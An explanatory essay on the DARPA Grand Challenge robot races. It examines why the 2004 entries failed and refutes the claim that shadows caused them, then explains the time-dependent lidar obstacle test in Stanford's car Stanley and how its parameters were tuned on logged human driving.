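# Obstacle detection and shadows in the robot car Stanley, and what they imply for safety cases for learned perception

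## The desert races of 2004 and 2005 and what stopped the first robots

Stanley is a Volkswagen Touareg that a team from Stanford University turned into a robot. On October 8, 2005, it drove 132 miles of desert near Primm, Nevada, with nobody on board or steering remotely, and beat 22 other vehicles to win the DARPA Grand Challenge. The win earned Stanford $2 million. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the research agency of the US Department of Defense. At the first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, which Stanford did not enter, no robot reached the eighth mile marker.

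Popular accounts of the two races are badly wrong about what went wrong in 2004. In these accounts, shadows caused many of the failures because the robots took them for obstacles, and the mistake went away after Stanley's builders had their car learn from recorded human driving. Many claims about learned systems follow the same pattern: the system failed, its makers trained it on better data, and now it works. Relying on such a claim where lives are at stake requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a fix has to begin with an accurate account of the original failure.

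### The route file, the corridor and the grid

DARPA ran the races because Congress had set a goal that one-third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. For the 2004 race, the agency offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cover a 142-mile desert route from Barstow, California, to Primm in less than ten hours, according to its later report to Congress (DARPA, 2006).

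About three hours before the start, each team received a CD containing the route. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004), the Carnegie Mellon University team's technical report, describes a file of 2,586 waypoints, each with a maximum speed and a sideways offset. The waypoints and offsets defined a corridor that the robot had to stay inside. Once a robot had started, the only radio link the rules allowed was a safety system that let race staff track it, pause it or shut it down.

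Waypoints and a good GPS receiver gave each robot the rough position of the road to Primm, so it did not have to find its own route. It still had to detect rocks, fence posts and ditches, as well as any GPS drift of a meter or two on a trail with a drop on one side. Mason, Radford and colleagues (2007) wrote in *The Golem Group/UCLA Autonomous Ground Vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge* that following waypoints was necessary but not sufficient.

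Most teams detected obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Because a lidar supplies its own light, shadows on the road do not affect it the way they affect a camera. The affordable scanners of the time swept the laser along a single line, so the software had to combine successive sweeps into a picture of the ground while the car bounced along. To do this, it needed an estimate of the car's pose, which is its position and orientation, including roll (tilt to the side) and pitch (tilt forward or back). Mason and colleagues warn that with scanners that sweep nearly level, small errors in pitch, roll or altitude can make the software classify terrain completely wrongly.

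Many of these robots built a drivability map, a grid of the ground ahead in which each cell is labeled drivable, obstacle or unknown. Two kinds of error in this map matter. A false alarm is drivable ground labeled as an obstacle, which makes the car swerve or stop unnecessarily. A missed obstacle is a real obstacle labeled as drivable, which the car then hits.

For the 2005 race, DARPA doubled the prize and screened entries much more strictly. It received 195 applications, up from 106 the year before, visited 118 teams, brought 43 to a qualifying course at the California Speedway and sent 23 to the desert. The teams got the exact route two hours before their start. The route had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees, tunnels that cut off GPS, and near the end a steep, narrow descent called Beer Bottle Pass with a sheer drop on one side.

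Five vehicles finished. Stanley averaged 19.1 miles per hour and took a little under seven hours. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles averaged 18.6 and 18.2, and the Gray Team from Louisiana averaged 17.5. TerraMax, a huge truck, averaged 10.2, and DARPA halted it at sunset for the safety of the crew following it. In DARPA's results table, at least 21 of the 23 starters went farther than the best robot of 2004. Many teams had overcome whatever stopped the first robots in a year and a half, most of them without Stanford's learning method.

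### How the 2004 entries ended

*Armor* (StrategyPage, 2004) lists what happened to all 15 finalists. Its wording matches the DARPA statements that John Nagle of Team Overbot collected that June in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004), written for teammates whose own vehicle had dropped out. Two finalists withdrew before the start, so 13 robots set off. The table follows the *Armor* list, with entries grouped by the kind of fault that best fits what is known.

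| Kind of fault | Entry | Miles | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | Team TerraHawk | – | Did not start |
| Withdrawn | The Blue Team | – | Did not start |
| Start area | Virginia Tech | 0 | Brakes locked |
| Start area | Axion Racing | 0 | Circled the wrong way |
| Start area | Team CajunBot | 0 | Brushed a wall on leaving the chute |
| Start area | Palos Verdes High School | 0 | Hit a wall |
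| Mechanical or vehicle control | Team ENSCO | 0.2 | Flipped over in its first right-angle turn |
| Mechanical or vehicle control | The Golem Group | 5.2 | Stopped on a steep hill with too little throttle |
| Perception | Team CIMAR | 0.45 | Tangled itself in wire |
| Perception | Team TerraMax | 1.2 | Halted and could not proceed, after trouble with bushes |
| Perception | Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 | Hung up on a football-sized rock |
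| Planning and route-keeping | SciAutonics I | 0.75 | Left the route and could not find it again in 90 minutes |
| Planning and route-keeping | Team Caltech | 1.3 | Veered off through a fence and could not get back |
| Planning and route-keeping | SciAutonics II | 6.7 | Stuck in an embankment |
| Planning and route-keeping | Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | 7.4 | Left the trail in a hairpin and caught on a berm |

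The grouping involves some guesswork, because DARPA's observers recorded what they could see from outside. A robot that drove into a wall may have failed to detect it, detected it but steered badly, or had a stuck steering motor. There is very little information about the start-area failures other than Virginia Tech's brakes. Reports also differ on simple facts. In the list, Team ENSCO's vehicle flipped in a turn, but Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) reports that it jumped into roadside bushes and then flipped.

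The Golem Group's pickup sat on the hill for 50 minutes, in gear, with the engine running. Mason and colleagues, who built it, blame a safety limit on the throttle that they had set too conservatively. The limit kept the truck from applying enough throttle to climb, and its perception was not at fault. An onlooker might well have guessed that the robot had misclassified the slope as a wall, which shows the risk of diagnosing a failure from a robot's outward behavior alone.

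TerraMax is the only 2004 entry with a documented false obstacle. According to DARPA, the truck several times sensed bushes near the road, backed up and corrected itself before it stopped at mile 1.2. Its builders at Ohio State University, Qi Chen, Ümit Özgüner and Keith Redmill, published their findings from the log in a passage that the blogger jjwiseman (2004) reproduced in *TerraMax*. The onboard communication network had malfunctioned, and the software that combined the sensor readings had stopped updating the map. A bush that had once been in front of the truck therefore stayed in front of it on the map, wherever it went. This ended the run, and for the planner it was equivalent to any other false alarm, but it came from a network fault rather than from the lighting.

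Digital Auto Drive's pickup was the robot most likely to be stopped by shadows that morning, because it had no lidar. Popular Science's *DARPA Grand Challenge 2004* (2004) singled the team out for building a 3-D map of the course in real time from video cameras alone. Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge* reported from the race that two color cameras were the truck's only means of sensing the ground ahead. Professional roboticists had doubted that the truck would get far, but it traveled the third-longest distance in the race.

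Accounts differ on how that run ended. According to DARPA, officials paused the truck to let a tow vehicle pass, and it got stuck on the rock when it started again. Bruce Hall, one of the two brothers who built it, told Scientific American that the truck had come to a fork, steered between left and right, and then not accelerated hard enough to climb over the rock under its front wheel. Nagle guessed that the system needed motion to judge depth and so was blind after the pause, which seems inconsistent with the truck's pair of cameras, since two cameras can judge depth without motion. A year later, Team Overbot's *DARPA Grand Challenge 2005 Technical Paper* (2005) added that the Digital Auto Drive team "admits privately" to having done little more than follow the centerline between waypoints, but that is hearsay from a competitor and should be treated with caution. In every version, the truck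 met a real rock and shadows played no part.

The remaining robots failed to stay on the road. Sandstorm, Carnegie Mellon's entry, and SciAutonics II got stuck within a mile of each other on the same mountain trail, one on the inside of its route and the other against the rock face. Scientific American reported that the two teams later compared notes and suspected a shared problem with how their robots relied on GPS. Caltech's run had ended much earlier, when its vehicle knocked down fencing on one side of a gate where Sandstorm had already knocked down some of the posts on the other.

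*Darpa's Robo Race Fix Cars That Think* (2004) paraphrases DARPA officials as saying that the robots in that spring's race got stuck because they were "half-blind and stone dumb", meaning that they could make little sense of the world around them and did not learn from experience. This is a fair description of the field as a whole, but the best robot's logs contradict it as an explanation of why that robot stopped.

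### What Sandstorm detected and what it did

Urmson and colleagues published an incident-by-incident account of the run by Sandstorm, a Humvee, within three months of the event. Sandstorm drove for 25 minutes before it got stuck. In that time it had six episodes of what they call off-nominal behavior, and they give a cause for each.

Some background on the steering is needed to follow them. In the hours before the start, a planning program and 14 human editors turned DARPA's corridor into a much more exact route, using aerial images, elevation data and GPS tracks that the team had recorded on the ground. On the road, the software adjusted this planned route using a long-range laser scanner on a stabilized mount. Each sweep of the scanner gave a line of points across the ground ahead. The software rated every point with a cost between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe), computing three separate measures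 of slope and roughness and keeping the worst. It then grouped neighboring low-cost points into regions, found the center of the safe region, and shifted the path toward it. The shift followed the rule

u(next) = u(now) + K_p · e + K_d · ė

where u is the control output, e comes from the sideways distance between the planned path and the center of the safe region, ė is the rate at which e changes, and the two constants K set how hard the software corrects. The rule gives smooth steering. It also means that the car responds to a sudden obstacle only as fast as the constants let it.

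Eight minutes and 43 seconds into the run, Sandstorm approached an opening about 3.6 meters wide between two fence posts. The car was about 2.25 meters wide and slightly too far left. The laser data showed the posts and the software correctly classed them as obstacles, but the car still hit one. The path planner assumed that trails have rough edges running alongside them, which is reasonable for trails but not for gates. It recorded an obstacle where the current laser line crossed the path, so the detour it computed bulged out behind the post instead of beside it. The control loop was also over-damped and barely moved the path. Nineteen seconds later, Sandstorm hit a second post at the same crossing for the same reason. A little over two minutes after the first impact, it hit a third post, which was reinforced, and pushed against it for almost two minutes until the post gave way. According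 to the published account of the run, the flaw was a known weakness of the system.

The car had no way to stop for an obstacle. For the qualifying runs, the team had written a module that halted the car when an obstacle lay in its path, and it worked reliably on the qualifying course. But the module also classed gently sloping hills as obstacles, so the team removed it for the race. This prevented false alarms on the desert's hills but left the car more likely to hit real obstacles, because no other function would have stopped it in front of a post.

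Between the second and third posts, Sandstorm braked to a halt on an open trail, waited about five seconds, and drove on. To anyone watching, it must have looked as if the robot had detected an obstacle that wasn't there. Urmson and colleagues attributed the halt to a spurious signal in the government-issued emergency stop system, which had also produced such signals in testing, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The length of the halt fits this explanation, since the controller held the brakes for at least five seconds after a pause signal. Obstacle detection could not have caused the halt because the race software could not order a stop.

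After another 13 minutes of winding trail, Sandstorm drifted left and struck a large boulder hard enough to throw it off the road. The sensors had detected this obstacle too, but the team's planned route limited how far the software could move the path, and here the limits narrowed to a corridor one meter wide. That might have been harmless if the planned route had followed the middle of the road, but it ran about a meter to the left, for reasons the team could not establish. The logs show the car keeping to the right-hand edge of the corridor, following the real road as well as it could, until the corridor narrowed and forced it left into the rough. The team concluded that the car would have avoided the boulder with looser limits.

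At 25 minutes and 11 seconds, Sandstorm entered a hairpin bend on the Daggett switchbacks. Early in testing, when the scanner's mount did not yet point reliably, the team had added filters that discarded laser data if the safe region seemed to jump too far from one sweep to the next. The planned route was made of straight segments that met at a sharp angle at the bend, and this angle triggered the filters. The discarded data was good and still gave a reasonable classification of the trail. With no laser data left, the software switched to following GPS alone.

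GPS error, the straight-line segments of the route, and the steering method, which tends to cut corners, then pushed the car toward the inside of the curve. They contributed about equally and together put Sandstorm 1.5 to 2 meters left of the road's center. One wheel went over the edge, and the car slid along the berm onto a buried rock. Its wheels spun for some 400 seconds, melting the rubber off the front tires, before the crew behind it shut it down.

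None of the six episodes began with a false alarm, and in all four collisions with posts and the boulder, the obstacle was in the sensor data. The failures occurred after detection, in the planner, the corridor limits and a filter. According to the paper, error in Sandstorm's estimated pose also contributed, and with zero GPS error the car would probably have come through. By the same account, though, the error was within the range that the navigation software should have been able to correct.

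Other people had confident explanations before this report came out, and some kept them afterward. In May 2004 Route Fifty reported, in an article based mainly on an interview with the team's technical adviser Jay Gowdy, that the Humvee had broken off its front fender, lost its sensors with it, and continued on GPS alone. Gowdy also co-wrote the later report, in which the sensors work until the end and software discards their data. Nagle took the fence posts as proof that line scanners could not do the job, since Carnegie Mellon had the fanciest one ever built and still "crashed into a very clear obstacle". But the scanner had detected the posts, so the crash does not prove that. His broader complaint has more support, because Urmson and colleagues decided that planning from one laser line at a time had been a mistake and that future software should build a map.

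The Sandstorm team mentions light once in its account of race day. The car also carried a pair of stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views of the same scene, and the team looked through the recorded images after the race. The car had been heading east at about sunrise, and glare, exposure problems and reflections inside the camera dome had made much of the imagery unusable for standard stereo methods. The team wrote that the stereo system "would have been of little benefit" early in the race, which suggests it was not steering the car. Glare leaves the software without usable data, which is a different problem from the one in the shadow story, where the software finds an obstacle on clear ground.

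### Where the shadow explanation came from

An article in the January 2006 issue of *Popular Mechanics* reported that Stanley at first mistook "shadows and other harmless features" for obstacles, with a false-positive rate of 12 percent. Michael Montemerlo, who led the team's software work, said that about every 20 miles the car would detect an obstacle that wasn't there and drive into the bushes. The team then recorded human drivers and fed the log to a learning algorithm, and the false positives almost disappeared.

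Wikipedia's entry on Stanley cites this magazine article but goes further, stating that the log of human driving made the car better at detecting shadows and that shadows had caused many of the vehicle failures in the 2004 race. The article contains no such statement. The 12 percent figure describes early testing of Stanley, which did not exist as a robot in March 2004 and whose team did not take part in that race. According to the article, Stanford learned from the 2004 race that GPS alone could not cope with all the hazards off the road.

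In the original remark, Montemerlo's quoted words concern obstacles that weren't there; the word "shadows" appears only in the writer's sentence around them. According to the same article, the program that labeled the ground as free or occupied used lidar data, and a cast shadow does not change how long a laser pulse takes to come back. Somebody on the team may have said "shadow" in the sense lidar engineers sometimes use, for the patch of ground behind an object that the laser cannot reach, and the writer may have taken it for the ordinary kind, but nothing in the article confirms this guess. In its engineering papers, the team attributes the false obstacles to small errors in the car's estimated tilt.

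Thomas Strat, DARPA's deputy program manager for the 2004 race, told CNN afterward that some vehicles followed the GPS waypoints well but could not sense obstacles, while others sensed obstacles well but strayed from the waypoints or "were scared of their own shadow, hallucinating obstacles when they weren't there". Strat had watched the race and presumably knew of robots that stopped or swerved for nothing, so the remark is decent evidence that false alarms happened in 2004. It is not evidence that shadows caused them, because "scared of one's own shadow" is a stock phrase for being timid, and the second half of the remark explains what Strat meant by it. The idea that shadows confused the robots may well have started with this remark, although no document connects the two.

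The builders who went through their logs and reported what they found traced the failures to causes other than shadows: planning and filtering for Sandstorm, a throttle limit for the Golem Group, and a dead network link for TerraMax. No one seems to have published a detailed cause for the robots that hit walls, circled in the start area or wandered off the route, so a shadow can't be ruled out for those. The conditions were right for it, because the first robots left at 6:30 in the morning under a low sun, when every bush casts a long shadow across the sand, and several vehicles carried cameras.

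Teams preparing for the 2005 race had good reason to look for the real hazards, and they were not worried about shadows either. Team Overbot's lessons from 2004 were to stay on ill-defined dirt roads, follow waypoints precisely, and not rely on manual planning or stored terrain data. Its trouble with false obstacles came from tumbleweeds, which its lidar could not tell from rocks. Mason and colleagues had the same problem with plants in general, which appear steep-sided in laser data even when a truck could drive straight over them. Along with TerraMax's bush, these reports make vegetation a better-documented source of false obstacles in these races than shadows.

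The claim that shadows caused many of the 2004 failures has no support in DARPA's list, the teams' reports cited here, or the article that the encyclopedia entry cites for it. False alarms did occur in 2004, according to Strat and TerraMax's log, but they account for few of the runs whose endings anyone has explained. In testing for the 2005 race, Stanley's lidar software also detected false obstacles, often enough to send the car into the bushes.

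## The fixed height threshold and its false alarms

Stanley carried five lidars on its roof rack, pointing forward and down at slightly different angles, so that each met the road at a different distance ahead. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) reports that each lidar swept its beam from side to side 75 times a second and measured 181 distances per sweep, at half-degree intervals. At 25 miles per hour the car moved about 15 centimeters between sweeps, so each line of points landed a little farther along the road than the last.

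The software turned each distance measured by lidar into a point in space. It used the car's estimated pose at the moment of measurement to work out where the lidar was and which way the beam pointed, then placed the point at the measured distance along the beam. Each point had three coordinates, of which the height, Z, matters most here. Together the lidars produced about 68,000 points a second, which accumulated into a point cloud. A separate program estimated the pose 100 times a second by combining data from GPS, a GPS compass, motion sensors and wheel speeds.

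### The height test

To fill in its drivability map, the software compared the heights of nearby points in the cloud. With δ as the height threshold, the basic rule for a cell was:

- obstacle, if any two nearby points have |Z₁ − Z₂| > δ
- drivable, if no pair does and at least one point fell in the cell
- unknown, if no point fell in the cell

The Stanford Racing Team's technical paper, written shortly before the 2005 race, defines an obstacle as a rapid change in elevation of more than 15 centimeters, and the journal article uses the same value in the test it reports. The rule uses only height, so a shadow cannot trigger it.

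Under this rule, one pair of points with an erroneous height difference above the threshold is enough to mark a cell as an obstacle, however many other pairs show level ground. A cell with 50 points has 1,225 pairs, and any one of them can cause a false alarm.

### What half a degree of tilt does

Suppose the software believes that the car's nose points half a degree higher than it really does. Every point it computes will then sit too high, by an amount that grows with distance:

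height error = distance × tan(tilt error)

The tangent of half a degree is about 0.0087, so an error of that size makes a point 30 meters away, the farthest Stanley's lidars were aimed, appear 26 centimeters too high. The height error passes the 15-centimeter threshold at about 17 meters. At 22 meters, the range at which the system worked reliably in practice, the error is 19 centimeters, so flat road can appear to contain a step taller than the threshold.

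The false alarms come from tilt errors that change between the first measurement of a patch of ground and the second. A constant error would not cause them. If the tilt estimate were always half a degree off, flat ground would look like a gentle ramp, and two points 20 centimeters apart would differ in height by less than 2 millimeters. The team also periodically calibrated the lidars against objects of known size, which corrects fixed errors in how the sensors are mounted.

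Stanley often measured the same patch of ground at different times. The lidar aimed farthest ahead scanned it first, and the others followed as the car drew closer. At 25 miles per hour, a beam aimed 11 meters ahead reaches a patch about a second after one aimed 22 meters ahead. Bumps caused more repeat measurements, because when the car pitches, a beam can swing back over road it has already scanned. The two scans then use different estimates of the car's tilt. Thrun and colleagues show a case where this happened on an ordinary road. The fixed height threshold produced a phantom obstacle in the middle of the road, large enough to force the car off it.

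Stavens and Thrun (2012), in *A Self-Supervised Terrain Roughness Estimator for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, report even larger height errors on Stanley, more than 50 centimeters for pose errors of around half a degree. The formula gives only about 26 centimeters at 30 meters. If one measurement were 26 centimeters too high and another 26 too low, the errors would add up to 52 centimeters, though Stavens and Thrun may not have arrived at their figure this way.

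The team measured this effect on a reference set of labeled terrain, known to be drivable because a person had driven over it. With the threshold at 15 centimeters, the simple rule marked 12.6 percent of that area as obstacle, which is almost certainly the 12 percent that *Popular Mechanics* reported. That figure is a share of the ground, not a count of incidents. The car could hardly have moved if one cell in eight had been blocked at random, yet Michael Montemerlo spoke of a swerve about every 20 miles. The false obstacles came in clumps, one for each time the tilt estimate went wrong, and a clump at the edge of the road may not have affected the steering.

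The evidence for blaming pose error is a graph of flat ground in the same article. It plots the apparent height difference between two measurements against the time between them. Some of the differences are enormous, and the size of the error is strongly correlated with the delay. A bush or a real bump would produce a height difference just as readily in measurements taken a hundredth of a second apart as in measurements a second apart, so an error that grows with the delay points to the drifting pose estimate. The article doesn't break the 12.6 percent down by cause, so brush or small humps may account for some of it, but nothing in the data suggests that they were the main problem.

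### Why a higher threshold is no cure

Raising δ could remove the phantom obstacles, but absorbing a 26-centimeter error would require a threshold above 26 centimeters, and the car would then drive into any rock shorter than that. Even with a threshold of 20 centimeters, the car could miss a rock like the football-sized one that stopped Digital Auto Drive in 2004, because a football is only about 17 centimeters thick.

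The right threshold depends on the car, because the test is meant to find things the car can't drive over. Lakhotia, Maida and colleagues give this reason for their choice in *CajunBot*. Their six-wheeled robot from the University of Louisiana used a height threshold of 23 centimeters, 2 more than its ground clearance. Raising the threshold further to reduce false alarms from sensor noise would have meant ignoring rocks that could hit the robot's underside.

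Some pose systems measured tilt accurately enough to avoid the problem, but they cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which was too much for the Stanford team. Another option is a well-known method called iterative closest point, which aligns overlapping scans and treats any remaining mismatch as pose error. Stavens and Thrun rejected it for this kind of driving because laser points are sparse at long range and two scans rarely hit the same ground.

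A single threshold also applies equally to all pairs of points, although some pairs are far more reliable than others. Two points from consecutive sweeps have nearly the same tilt error, which mostly cancels when the software subtracts one height from the other. Much less of the error cancels when the points are taken a second apart. A threshold low enough to take advantage of the more reliable pairs will therefore raise false alarms on the less reliable ones.

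### Letting the threshold depend on time

Stanley's replacement test allowed for more error as the time between two measurements grew. The team described the drift with a first-order Markov model, in which each new error is the previous error plus a small random change. Independent random changes partly cancel, so the typical error grows more slowly than the number of steps. It is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, that grows in proportion to time. The test therefore treats the difference in height between two points as a normal distribution with

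variance = s² × Δt, or standard deviation σ = s × √Δt

where Δt is the time between the measurements and s sets how fast the estimate drifts.

Some made-up but plausible numbers show the effect. Let the standard deviation be 2 centimeters after a tenth of a second. After a full second, ten times as long, it is √10 times as large, or 6.3 centimeters. Suppose the software should mark an obstacle only when it can be 95 percent confident that the true difference exceeds 15 centimeters. In a normal distribution, 5 percent of the values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the measured difference has to clear

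15 cm + 1.645 × σ

That puts the threshold at about 18 centimeters for the pair a tenth of a second apart and about 25 centimeters for the pair a second apart.

The table compares this test with two fixed thresholds, using the same invented drift. Each figure is the chance that one pair of points triggers an obstacle detection.

| What the two points measure | Fixed 15 cm | Fixed 25 cm | Time-dependent |
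|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, 1 s apart | 1.7% | 0.007% | 0.006% |
| 20 cm rock and the ground beside it, 0.1 s apart | 99% | 0.6% | 80% |
| 20 cm rock and the ground beside it, 1 s apart | 79% | 21% | 20% |

A false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent per pair is too high, because a cell contains many pairs and a single false alarm is enough to mark the cell as an obstacle. Raising the fixed threshold to 25 centimeters removes nearly all these false alarms, but the software then almost never detects a 20-centimeter rock, even in its best data. The time-dependent test produces just as few false alarms on flat ground and still has a good chance of detecting the rock from a fresh pair.

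The 15-centimeter threshold finds the rock more often in both rows, so the new test misses more obstacles but raises far fewer false alarms. That trade is good only if the car gets several new measurements of a rock before reaching it. At 75 sweeps a second it usually will, but it may not get that many chances to detect a narrow post that returns only a few points.

### An inequality that seems to run backward

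The journal article prints the test in this form:

p(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α

Here p is the probability that the true height difference exceeds the threshold, and the article calls α a confidence threshold, giving 0.05 as an example. Taken literally, the test marks an obstacle whenever the chance of one exceeds 5 percent. Obstacles are harder to rule out when a pair is noisy, so noisy pairs would raise more alarms, which defeats the purpose of the test.

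With the drift from the example, the threshold would fall to about 12 centimeters for measurements a tenth of a second apart and to about 5 centimeters for those a second apart. After roughly a second and a half, two points at the same height would count as an obstacle. A car running this rule would have seen more phantom obstacles than one using the fixed 15-centimeter threshold.

Setting α to 0.95 in the same inequality gives the 18 and 25 centimeters worked out above. Most likely, 0.05 is the accepted risk of error, as in an ordinary statistical test, and was put into a formula that needs the confidence level instead. The test's reported behavior fits this explanation. In the journal article's example, the probabilistic test removes the phantom obstacle from the middle of the road. *Probabilistic Terrain Analysis For High-Speed Desert Driving* (Thrun, Montemerlo and Aron, 2006) reports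 that the method identified obstacles with nearly 100 percent accuracy at speeds of up to 35 miles per hour, which would be very unlikely if the rule marked level ground as an obstacle after a second and a half. The value 0.05 was only an example, since the team tuned α, δ and the drift settings on logged human driving.

### Two measurements per cell

Comparing every new point with every earlier point in its cell would have been slow, and storing them all would have taken a lot of memory. The team found that storing two measurements per cell was enough.

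With a fixed threshold, the software needs to store only the lowest and highest earlier points. If a new point is more than 15 centimeters above at least one earlier point, it is also more than 15 centimeters above the lowest, and if it is more than 15 centimeters below at least one, it is also that far below the highest.

The time-dependent test uses the same idea, except that older measurements constrain new ones less. Each stored point sets an upper and a lower height limit for later points, and these limits move apart as the point ages. The software checks each new point against the two stored points. If the new point breaks a limit, the software marks the cell as an obstacle and stops testing that cell. Otherwise, the new point replaces the stored point for each limit it tightens.

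Thrun and colleagues argue that the replaced point can never matter again, because the newer point will reveal any obstacle the older one would have revealed. This isn't strictly true when the standard deviation grows as the square root of time. With the drift from the example, if the newer point is measured one second after the older one and is 2 centimeters higher, it sets the lower ceiling at first. After about seven seconds, though, the older point's ceiling is lower by a few millimeters. By then, a car going 25 miles per hour has traveled more than 70 meters and left the cell behind, so the shortcut makes no difference in practice.

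### Errors that elapsed time does not capture

Time is a convenient but imperfect proxy for pose error. Half a degree of tilt moves a point 30 meters away three times as far as a point 10 meters away, but the published model does not account for distance. It also uses the same drift rate on smooth roads as on washboard roads. After the race, Stavens and Thrun developed a detector of rough ground, for which they added a term that gives less weight to measurements taken while the car was rolling or pitching quickly.

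They also have the height error itself rising linearly with time, whereas in the journal article its variance rises linearly. If the error were 2 centimeters after a tenth of a second, it would be 20 centimeters after a second in their account and 6.3 in the article's, and the bar would be at 48 centimeters instead of 25. Stavens and Thrun did not have to choose between the two, because the exponent in their formula is fitted to data.

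CajunBot's builders met a similar problem and solved it more crudely. The height reported by their positioning system drifted by 10 to 25 centimeters even when the robot stood still, enough to make a flat surface look uneven. Their software compared only points measured within three seconds of each other, and it required more than 12 detections before accepting an obstacle on height alone. A time cutoff is easy to build and check, but it fully counts a pair of points measured 2.9 seconds apart while ignoring a pair measured 3.1 seconds apart. Repeated detections are also weaker evidence than they seem, because one bad tilt estimate can produce a dozen of them at once.

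Late data is a harder case. *ORT (other random topics)* (Zitnick, 2011), a set of course slides that draws on Thrun's own, attributes Stanley's trouble at mile 22.34 of the race to laser data that arrived 500 milliseconds late, and suggests a hard-drive or Linux problem as a possible cause. If the software stamped the late measurements with their time of arrival, it would have combined each one with the car's pose half a second after the measurement was taken. At 25 miles per hour the car moves more than 5 meters in that time, and on a rough road its pitch can change by far more than half a degree. Two such points could carry time stamps only a hundredth of a second apart, so the test would have applied its strictest standard to them just when their heights were least reliable.

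## Learning the detector's parameters from logged human driving

The time-dependent height test has several parameters whose values can't be looked up: how tall a step must be to count as an obstacle, how confident the software must be before it marks one, and how fast the tilt estimate drifts. Stanford's team recorded a person driving the car, then searched for the values that best separated the ground under the car from the ground off to the sides. For obstacle detection, the driver supplied only a record of which ground was safe to drive on, but the press described the process as driving lessons. *Robo-Race Winner Got Smart*, a news item published after the race, quotes a newspaper's comparison of Stanley to "any 16-year-old" learning from experienced drivers.

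### Labels from a drive over clear ground

To tune the detector, the team needed a lot of ground for which it already knew the right answer. Labeling recorded data by hand is tedious, so Thrun and colleagues got their labels from the driving itself:

1. A person drives the car, with instructions to stay on ground free of obstacles, while the computers log the sensor data.
2. Software labels every map cell the car passed over as drivable.
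3. It labels a strip of cells on each side of the track as obstacle.
4. The strips lie at a fixed distance from the track, which the team sets by hand for each stretch of the log, based on the average width of the road.

The drivable labels are very reliable because a car has just driven over that ground, but the obstacle labels are mostly wrong because the desert beside a dirt road is often as flat as the road. The team knew this and reported that the tuning worked anyway.

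A little algebra shows how it could. Suppose real obstacles fill a share q of the strips. The detector marks a share d of those obstacles and, by mistake, a share f of any flat ground. It then marks

- on the driven track: f
- in the strips: q·d + (1 − q)·f

Subtracting the track's share from the strips' share leaves q·(d − f). The wrong labels shrink this difference, but it is still largest for the settings with the widest margin between detections and false alarms.

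This only works if flat ground beside the road causes false alarms as often as the road does. The score also has to compare shares of area. If it counted correct cells, and the two strips together covered twice the area of the track, marking flat ground as obstacle could raise the score, because it would add more correct cells in the strips than it removed on the track. Thrun and colleagues don't print their scoring function, but their tuned detector marked almost nothing on the track, so they presumably avoided this problem.

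### The search for parameter values

The search adjusted the height threshold δ, the confidence value α and the noise settings. The noise settings describe how the pose error drifts over time and how much laser measurements scatter even when taken in quick succession.

The team designed everything else by hand, and the search could not change it. They chose to compare the heights of nearby points, to model the error as normally distributed and to let its variance grow with elapsed time.

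Stanley's team tuned the detector's parameters by coordinate ascent, which adjusts one parameter at a time. Starting from an initial guess, the program changes a parameter by a fixed step and scores the result on the logged data. It keeps the new value if the score improves, then moves on to the next parameter. When no step of the current size improves the score, the program halves the step, and it stops once the step falls below a preset minimum. Stanley's software could replay recorded sensor data as if the car were driving, so the team could test many settings on the same stretch of desert.

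In an example with invented numbers, the height threshold starts at 15 centimeters and the step is 4. A threshold of 19 scores worse and 11 scores better, so the program keeps 11 and adjusts the confidence value next. Some rounds later, no 4-centimeter step improves the score, so the program tries steps of 2 centimeters and then 1, and might end up with a threshold of 12.

The result is a local optimum, meaning that no small change to a single parameter improves it, but changing two at once might. This is a minor concern because, with so few parameters, the team could have restarted the search from several guesses.

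The parameters also overlap. Leaving out the scatter, the test marks an obstacle when the measured height difference exceeds

δ + z × s × √Δt

where s and Δt are the drift rate and the elapsed time, as before, and z is the number of standard deviations that goes with the chosen confidence. Only the product of z and s matters. A drift of 6.3 centimeters after one second with 95 percent confidence gives the same detector as a drift of 10.4 centimeters with 84 percent confidence, and no amount of driving data could tell the two apart. The tuned drift rate is therefore not a measurement of how good Stanley's pose system was.

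In this simplified form, the driving data determined only two numbers, the threshold's starting height and how fast it rises with time, or three if the scatter is included. Having so few parameters helps anyone who has to approve such a system, because an engineer can plot the threshold against elapsed time on a single graph and see how tall a rock it would let through. This is not possible with a learned classifier that has thousands of parameters.

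### From 12.6 percent to 0.002 percent

On separate test data, false alarms fell from 12.6 percent of the driven area to 0.002 percent. In the strips beside the track, the share of ground marked as obstacle fell only from 22.6 to 22.0 percent.

The first result is very good, even if the exact figure is uncertain. The map's cells were 30 centimeters square, so a car about two meters wide passes over roughly 36,000 of them in a mile. A false-positive rate of 12.6 percent would produce about 4,500 false obstacles over that distance, while a rate of 0.002 percent would produce fewer than one.

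Such a low rate is hard to measure, though, because false alarms come in clumps. Thrun and colleagues don't give the size of their test set. If it covered ten miles, 0.002 percent would be about seven cells. A single phantom obstacle two meters square covers 44 cells, so one more of them would have raised the rate to about 0.014 percent. Zitnick's course slides give 0.02 percent, which may be a mistake or come from a different test set, but even at that rate the improvement is several hundredfold.

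The results don't show how much of the improvement comes from learning, because two things changed at once. The comparison is between the simple rule with its fixed threshold and the time-dependent test with tuned parameters. The slides label the two results "without learning" and "with learning", which attributes the whole improvement to learning. Thrun and colleagues are more careful and attribute it to the probabilistic test combined with the tuning. Separating the two effects would require a third result, for the time-dependent test with parameters set by hand, which the article doesn't include. The new form of the test probably accounts for much of the improvement, because it dealt directly with the cause of the phantom obstacles.

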